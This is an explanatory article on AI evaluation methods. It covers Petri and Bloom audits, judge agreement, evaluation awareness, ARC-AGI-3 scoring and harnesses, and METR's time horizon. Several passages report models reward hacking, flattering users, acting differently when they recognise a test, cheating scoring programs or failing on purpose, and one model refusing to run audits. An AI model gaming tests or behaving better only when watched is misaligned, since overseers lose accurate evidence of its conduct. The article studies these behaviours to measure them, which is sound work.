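When *p* is 1%, an evaluator has an 18% chance of finding the behavior in 20 tries and an 87% chance in 200. If one model gets 20 tries and an identical model gets 200, there is a 71% chance that the behavior will turn up only in the second. Unequal effort can even make the better model look worse. A model that misbehaves in 2% of scenarios has a 64% chance of being caught in 50 tries, while one that misbehaves in 1% has an 87% chance of being caught in 200.

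Finding no cases is also stronger evidence that a behavior is rare after a longer search. If 20 independent tries turn up no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With no cases in 200 tries, that upper limit falls to 1.5%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate. The paper's example is a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a problem that adding patients wouldn't fix. Similarly, the chance that a model misbehaves at least once in 200 tries is a different quantity from the chance that it misbehaves in one.

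Evaluators can therefore compare models under equal search effort, or measure rates on a separate sample. The sample has to be separate because the search has already selected scenarios in which the behavior occurred. If each of 200 scenarios has a 1% chance of triggering a behavior, about two will trigger it. If an evaluator keeps only those two, the observed rate is 100%, but each still has only a 1% chance of triggering the behavior when run again.

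### Bloom

Anthropic has released a tool for each purpose. Petri searches for many kinds of concerning behavior, and its experimenter can rewind a conversation to try another approach. Bloom measures how often a subject shows one behavior that a researcher has chosen. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) suggest using Petri to find a behavior and Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

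A Bloom test starts from a seed, a configuration file that describes the behavior to test, lists the models to use and may include example transcripts. The test has four stages.

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of what the test should measure.
2. **Ideation.** The experimenter writes detailed scenarios, each with a setting, a simulated user and the instructions that the subject will receive.
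3. **Rollout.** The experimenter plays out each scenario with the subject. It writes the user's messages and invents the output of any tools, adapting both to the subject's replies.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. A second model summarizes the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. One benchmark measures delusional sycophancy, which means encouraging a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. Each conversation has five turns, and a model might score highly for encouraging a user who believes they can communicate telepathically with a pet. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on this and three other behaviors, running three sets of 100 conversations for each model on each behavior. The benchmarks took only a few days to make.

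To check that Bloom could detect real differences, the researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or steadily growing enthusiasm. The experimenter and the judge couldn't see the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the altered models from ordinary ones on every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. This was a fairly easy test because the hidden instructions used the same description of the quirk as Bloom's seed.

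The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Part of that lead may come from the researchers having refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that these two models made. Bloom is less suitable for checking whether code works or a mathematical answer is right, because the judge may be unable to verify either.

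Bloom samples scenarios, but within each conversation the experimenter still searches for a way to produce the behavior, and it stops when it succeeds or runs out of turns. An elicitation rate of 30% therefore means that this experimenter succeeded in 30% of its scenarios within the turn limit, not that 30% of ordinary conversations would show the behavior.

### Independent tests of the judge

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, tested Bloom's approach with people outside the AI industry. They recruited 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, to label short AI conversations adapted to their country. The 1,860 labels covered six behaviors. The best judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with the majority label in each country at a weighted kappa of 0.633, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier correlation of 0.86, which is a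 different statistic.

Some of the disagreement was among the people themselves. The labels covered 11 questions about where a behavior begins, such as whether helping someone with a practical task counts as endorsing the delusion behind it. Only one question got the same majority answer in all 12 countries.

The results also changed with the setting of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when the scenarios named no country, but 2.72 when they were set in one of the 12 countries. The subject matter also differed, because the scenarios without a country dealt with the divide between American conservatives and progressives, while some of the others dealt with religion or colonial history. A single score for "political bias" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scenarios produced it.

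### Replacing the experimenter

Gupta and colleagues varied one part of Bloom at a time to see how the results changed. When different models wrote 100 political questions each, GPT-5's were almost all neutral, while Grok 4's leaned toward the Democrats. In another experiment, four models ran the same scenarios with a subject that had the growing-enthusiasm quirk. The altered and ordinary subjects differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 was the experimenter, compared with about 6 points for the other models.

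Rankings held up better than raw scores, but not always. The team ranked four Claude models by how often they favored their own work when they were supposed to judge neutrally. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 means identical), was 0.66 when the number of example transcripts varied and 0.63 when conversation length varied. It fell to 0.38, not significantly better than chance, when the experimenter's reasoning effort varied. The test identified the least biased model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under nearly every setting, but ordered the other three less reliably.

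Petri shows the same sensitivity. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran 20 audits for each pairing of two experimenters with two subjects. These are some of the average scores on Petri's 10-point scale. Here, reward hacking means using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task, and sycophancy means supporting a bad code change under pressure.

| Behavior | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol as experimenter | Grok 4.5 as experimenter |
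|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

Changing the experimenter from GPT-5.6 to Grok raised DeepSeek's sycophancy score by 1.7 points but lowered Grok's by 1, so evaluators can't correct for a new experimenter by adding a constant to every score. The samples are small, but the two shifts differ by about three standard errors. DeepSeek still scored as more sycophantic than Grok with both experimenters.

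Small additions to the experimenter's instructions also changed the scores. When GPT-5.6 received a related benchmark's abstract and transcripts, Grok's reward-hacking score rose from 1.70 to 6.12. Across the four pairings, the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The transcripts had no such effect when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking. Their three judge models agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.63 to 0.75.

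A fair comparison therefore needs the same starting instructions, search budget, experimenter and judge for every subject. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) runs each model on the same 181 starting instructions with each of two experimenters, and three judges score every transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the instructions could trigger a given behavior, and that number is largely arbitrary. Anthropic also uses an automated audit to track changes between its own models, and found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse on overall misaligned behavior than one of its Opus models.

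Bloom's developers ask users to publish the seed with every result. But the same seed can still produce new scenarios, and the same scenario can lead to a different conversation. When the researchers repeated each scenario five times, the ones with middling scores varied most. The current version lets evaluators keep more of the test constant. According to Meridian Labs' *Pipeline*, they can edit the scenarios as text files and reuse them on later models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) similarly used Bloom to draft scenarios for a benchmark that runs on separate software. For one-turn tests, Bloom can also give every model the same prompt, although this brings back the risk of contamination.

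Even a saved seed is of limited use if the experimenter model refuses to run the test. GPT-5.6 refused to run some of Slater and colleagues' audits of harmful compliance because its safeguards flagged a possible cybersecurity risk, so the team had to leave GPT-5.6's results for that behavior out of the analysis. If evaluators have to switch experimenters, they can use the new one to retest some earlier subjects. The sycophancy scores suggest they would need to retest several to learn how the scale has shifted.

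Independence is a separate concern when the company that makes a test also makes some of the models being tested. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations, and integrated Bloom with Petri.

### When the subject recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will overstate how safe it is in real use. Implausible users, inconsistent tool outputs or an overly convenient opportunity for misconduct can reveal that a model-written scenario is a test.

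Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in two main ways. The first is to count how often the subject mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. The second is the realism win rate, which is how often the subject judges a test transcript more realistic than a real one shown beside it. If it can't tell them apart, the test transcript should win about half the time. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the first measure as a lower bound on awareness and the second as closer to an upper bound, since a model may spot a test when asked but not otherwise.

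Among the 16 models in Bloom's benchmarks, only three Claude 4.5 models and Grok 4 repeatedly mentioned being tested. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six openly available models it examined represent tests and real use differently in at least some internal layers. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behavior.

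Testing whether awareness changes behavior is hard because making a scenario more realistic usually changes the scenario itself. In a Petri audit, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the experimenter draft several versions of each message. Copies of the subject then criticized the drafts and chose the most realistic one.

| Subject | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | Realism win rate, refined messages | Concerning behavior |
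|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The refined audits were also longer, subtler and more gradual, so the increases may not mean that three of the models had been on their best behavior. The Claude models were more likely to go along with the subtler requests. GPT-5.5 had mostly reacted to blunt requests and dramatic situations, which the refined audits removed.

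Anthropic had a similar problem with Petri 2.0. More realistic instructions and a filter for implausible messages reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging by the transcripts, some seem to have missed opportunities that were now less obvious.

Studies conflict on whether more realistic coding tests reduce reward hacking. A project from Anthropic's fellowship program gave the experimenter real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but reward hacking did not change significantly. Slater and colleagues found that a real codebase cut Grok's reward-hacking score from 4.78 to 1.32 when Grok was also the experimenter. When they reran the fellowship project's scenarios, their own 10-point scale showed a clear drop in three of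 four pairings, while the project's yes-or-no grading showed no significant effect. The coarser grading may have hidden a real decrease. It remains unclear whether the codebase made the subjects behave better or made the experimenter less inventive.

Making audits more realistic also leaves less computing power for search. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their refined audits with ordinary ones that used about as much computing power but had 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches of the conversation. The worst branch showed more concerning behavior than the refined audit but was much less realistic. Even the most realistic branch had a win rate of only 18% on Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for refinement on the same scenarios. The extra searching therefore found more misbehavior but gave less assurance that the subject wasn't acting for the test.

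*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that making individual prompts more realistic didn't make whole transcripts harder to recognize as tests, because the harmful scenarios and the unnatural structure of the conversations still revealed them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore starts from real agent sessions and has the experimenter continue them. It compares the realism of each continuation with that of the original session to measure how much was lost. A third of the real transcripts in its comparison set also contain misbehavior, so the judge can't identify a test just by noticing that the agent did something wrong.

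## Games with unstated rules: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive test, like Petri and Bloom, and consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many moves this takes. People built the games in advance, so different models can play the same ones. That rarely happens in a Petri or Bloom test, because the experimenter makes up the environment during the test.

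The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and prize competitions to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

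### From puzzles to games

The first two versions of the test consisted of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-1 stayed useful from 2019 to 2024, a long time for an AI benchmark.

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that models eventually did well on the puzzles partly by training on very similar ones. The test puzzles were secret, but a model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and learn from its own successful reasoning. As evidence, the foundation cites a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received a puzzle as a grid of integers, with no mention of ARC, and correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta. It had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles before, though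 this doesn't show how much of its score depended on them.

A static puzzle also gives every test-taker the same fixed set of examples, and the score records only whether those were enough. In a game, players gather the evidence themselves, one action at a time. If one player finishes a level in 20 actions and another in 200, both have succeeded, but the second needed ten times as much experience. The foundation's measure of this, action efficiency, counts the moves spent exploring as well as those spent carrying out a plan, so blind trial and error scores poorly. Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions, and a model can deliberate as long as it likes between moves.

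### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers relied on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

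Each game has at least six levels. The first introduces the controls and is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it. Later levels require the player to combine mechanics from earlier levels with new ones. In a maze game called tu93, for example, the player has to find a route, deal with guards and predict where patrols will move. The foundation ran up to a million random moves on each game to check that luck alone wouldn't beat the later levels.

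The games come in three sets. The 25 public games show people the format. The 55 semi-private games are for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The 55 fully private games are for the foundation's competition. The semi-private and fully private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less, and public and semi-private scores aren't comparable. The foundation keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

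### The scoring formula

The score for one level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

*a* is the number of actions the AI took to complete the level, and *h* is the human baseline, a typical number of actions for people who completed it. An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 scores (20/25)² = 64%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Without the squaring, an agent that took twice the baseline number of actions would still get half the credit, which the foundation considered too generous.

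Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, the score is

*E* = min[(1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + … + *n*)]

The second term is the weighted average of the level scores. The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. If an agent completes four of five levels, its score for the game can't exceed 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average across all games.

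To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because finishing any later would earn less than 4% for that level. But an agent must finish a level to reach the next, so stopping it also removes any chance of points on later levels. The rule could therefore reduce the score more for an agent that starts slowly and then understands the game.

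### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people from the general public (the technical report counts 486, across 414 candidate games). They attended 90-minute sessions at a testing center in San Francisco and earned about $130 plus $5 for every game they solved. Each person had one attempt at a game and had never seen it before, so the results measure learning rather than practice. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, but the score uses only actions, unlike METR's time horizon, which is based on human working time.

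About ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's description of the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans" refers to this threshold and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. Across the 25 public games, testers made 342 attempts and completed the game in 145 of them, a success rate of 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two out of 12 finished sp80. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the benchmark's own scale.

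The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this excludes people who got stuck, the baseline for a late level may come from a few of the better players. On the last level of sp80, it comes from two. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player on every level, which is harder than matching a typical player.

### The April 2026 scoring change

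Scoring was even stricter until April 2026. The baseline for each level was the second-best player's performance, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules after players and developers had submitted nearly a million results on the public games.

The foundation moved the baseline from close to the best human performance to the median player because one unlucky choice could dominate a player's score. In at least one level, an early choice that nobody could have known to avoid put the shortest solution out of reach. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level to 115%, so that strong levels can make up for a weak one. Previously, a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still end up below 100%.

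If the second-best player took 16 actions on a level, the median player took 20 and an AI took 25, the AI would score 41% on that level under the old baseline and 64% under the new one. On average, according to the foundation, the changes added only about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. The models released by then scored so close to zero that no reasonable baseline would have given them high scores. Scores from before and after the change still aren't quite comparable, but anyone with the action counts can recalculate the old ones.

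The change also made "human level" easier to reach, because a score of 100% no longer requires an AI to match the second-best of about ten people.

The *ARC-AGI-3* report is unclear about the maximum score for a level. Its text gives 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, which allows 132%. If an agent reached the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game and needed twice the human number of actions on the last, it would score 85% with the first maximum and 96.5% with the second.

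### The first six months

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten.

OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 Sol's score was suspiciously low, since the model had already beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the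 history grew beyond 175,000 characters.

OpenAI turned on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that using one standardized setup without provider-specific settings is the way to keep comparisons fair.

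The people in the human study didn't lose their train of thought after every move, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning puts it at an odd disadvantage. But the model was told in the official instructions that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could have written down everything it needed. Choosing what to write down is arguably part of the skill being tested.

Other teams went much further and built harnesses for this kind of game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. When a game's score was below 80, the team reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.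 In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 100% was on the public games, but the 30% matches Opus 5's score on the harder semi-private games, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.

ARC Prize had anticipated results like these and advised against reading them as progress in general intelligence. Before launch, it had paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that a specially built harness mostly reflects its builders' ingenuity. Two games are weak evidence for that conclusion, but high scores on public games can't refute it, because the builders could study those games.

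### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain nothing specific to games. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, that lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

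| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (approx.) | Provider Adapter cost (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

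The Provider Adapter gave higher scores for less money at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With reasoning turned off, there is presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so that gain probably comes mostly from how the adapter handles a long history.

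ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it, which is closer to how customers use it. But these features differ between providers, so a gap between two models' adapter scores may come from the models or from the adapters.

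Comparing scores across the two setups is misleading. In September, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledged making this mistake in its launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

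### Fewer moves than people

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Each baseline comes from a small number of people, but this is unlikely to matter much with such a wide margin. However, Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

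ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, because an AI might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person. This held only for brute-force methods. Frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game and make no progress, or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. If so, counting actions adds less to a simple record of success than the designers had hoped, at least for the strongest models.

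The game records give some idea of how Astra did it. It invented a compact notation for its notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. In a separate experiment, the foundation also let it run code, and it wrote small programs for each game. In tu93 it began with a maze solver, then added one program for combat and another for patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. The people in the study could not run code and had no notepad, so the foundation treats the experiment with code as a test of the model and its tools together.

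### Results since September

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists several more models near the top, ending with GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on November 17. The page doesn't label the harness, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports Standard scores that the foundation released on December 4. Claude Fable 5.2's unlabeled 97.7% is far above its Standard score, so it presumably comes from the Provider Adapter.

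| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model wins. Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness but about two points behind it in the Provider Adapter. The benchmark can still separate the four models in the Standard harness, where their scores span 31 points. In their own adapters, the top models are within three points of each other, so the benchmark is saturated for them there.

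Changing the harness also affected scores more than most model upgrades did. It changed these four models' scores by 16 to 48 points, whereas upgrading from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra added less than 8 points in the Standard harness. The clear exception is the upgrade from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which added 55 points.

Smaller and cheaper models score much lower. In October a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. But teams in the foundation's competition got much higher scores from open models that ran offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.6%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable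 scripts in files, so they didn't lose them when the conversation grew too long. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, not just memory.

### What rapid saturation means

The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, so making the test interactive did not make it last. The games are still a fixed set of tasks with an automatic score, so Kapoor and colleagues' warning about training on similar tasks applies to them too. A developer could generate millions of similar games, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier puzzles. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but it doesn't prevent training on similar ones. No public evidence shows that such training explains Astra's score.

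The scores do support the narrower conclusion that the best models, given a way to remember what they have learned, can now work out unfamiliar games with fixed rules in fewer moves than people who succeed at the same games. In March, the benchmark's makers had singled out this ability as missing.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but does not consider Astra an AGI. It had warned at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Its reasons are that the games are small and tightly bounded, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of discovering rules that a designer has already written.

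## Measuring tasks by human working time: METR's time horizon

A score of 80% on one benchmark can't be compared with 80% on another, and neither score measures how much work a model can do. The evaluator METR instead expresses ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to complete tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

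The scale has no maximum because evaluators can always add longer tasks, but METR ran out of long tasks in little over a year.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Joining short tasks also doesn't make a long one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour math problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

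### Timing people and running agents

In early 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. A measurement has five steps.

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If there is no reliable time, METR uses an estimate or the time from a quality check.
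2. Staff try the new model on a small development set, choose a harness and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability.
3. The agent attempts each task in a larger test set six times, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.
4. Staff check the attempts for cheating and check that the agent had enough tokens.
5. They fit a curve to the successes and failures and read off the horizon.

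METR checks for cheating because an agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged attempts and change the scores where necessary. A few missed cases could matter a lot at the top of the scale, where only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR has also changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. A model that fails on purpose would get a score that is too low, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes improvements to the automated monitors that look for both cheating and deliberate failure.

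### From pass rates to a time horizon

The fitted curve gives the probability *P* that a model completes a task that takes people a time *t*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* (beta) measures how sharply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty. But METR sets each task's difficulty from human time instead of estimating it from the models' results. It also fits a slope for each model, whereas item response theory fits one for each item. METR can therefore fit each model separately, and adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

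The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that 20 similar tasks don't count as 20 independent pieces of evidence. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

METR's data file lists time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 of about 4.9 hours at a 50% success rate and 49 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is a sixth of the 50% horizon, so (1/4)^(1/*β*) is 1/6 and *β* is about 0.77. With this *β*, the same curve implies a horizon for every other success rate.

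| Success rate | Implied horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9 hours |
| 80% | 49 minutes |
| 90% | 17 minutes |
| 95% | 6.5 minutes |
| 99% | 46 seconds |

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. The curve has only two parameters, so results on tasks of several hours help determine the 46-second figure. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more short tasks with reliable human times, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model would fail at least 2% of the time and no model would have a 99% horizon.

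A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### New tasks in January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the suite's first major revision. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

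A time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, so METR also retested 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new suite. These are some of the results.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
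| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But the older models' horizons went down and the newer models' went up, which shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Without the retests, readers would have mistaken some of this change for faster progress.

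METR had also switched from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see how much the switch mattered, it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old software and Inspect. The horizon for o3 was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with Inspect, and the horizons for the other two models changed by only a minute. Most of the change in the scores therefore came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

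The comparison with the oldest models is weaker. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required substantial changes to the harness, so METR kept their old estimates and combined them with the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the trend now uses estimates from two different sets of tasks.

### How the analysis affects the result

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had been penalizing steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours on the original suite, rose to 5.3 on the revised one, and fell to 4.9 after the correction.

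METR's note on the correction tests several other assumptions. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, was the most sensitive to them.

| Analysis | 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| Counting all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leaving out public tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5.3 hours |

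In the second row, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is a quarter shorter without its occasional failures on very easy tasks, even though its record improves. Those failures made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

METR doubts that contamination explains why the horizon fell when public tasks were excluded. Most of the drop came from a few machine learning optimization tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar work elsewhere. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The drop more likely shows that a handful of tasks can change a strong model's horizon by hours.

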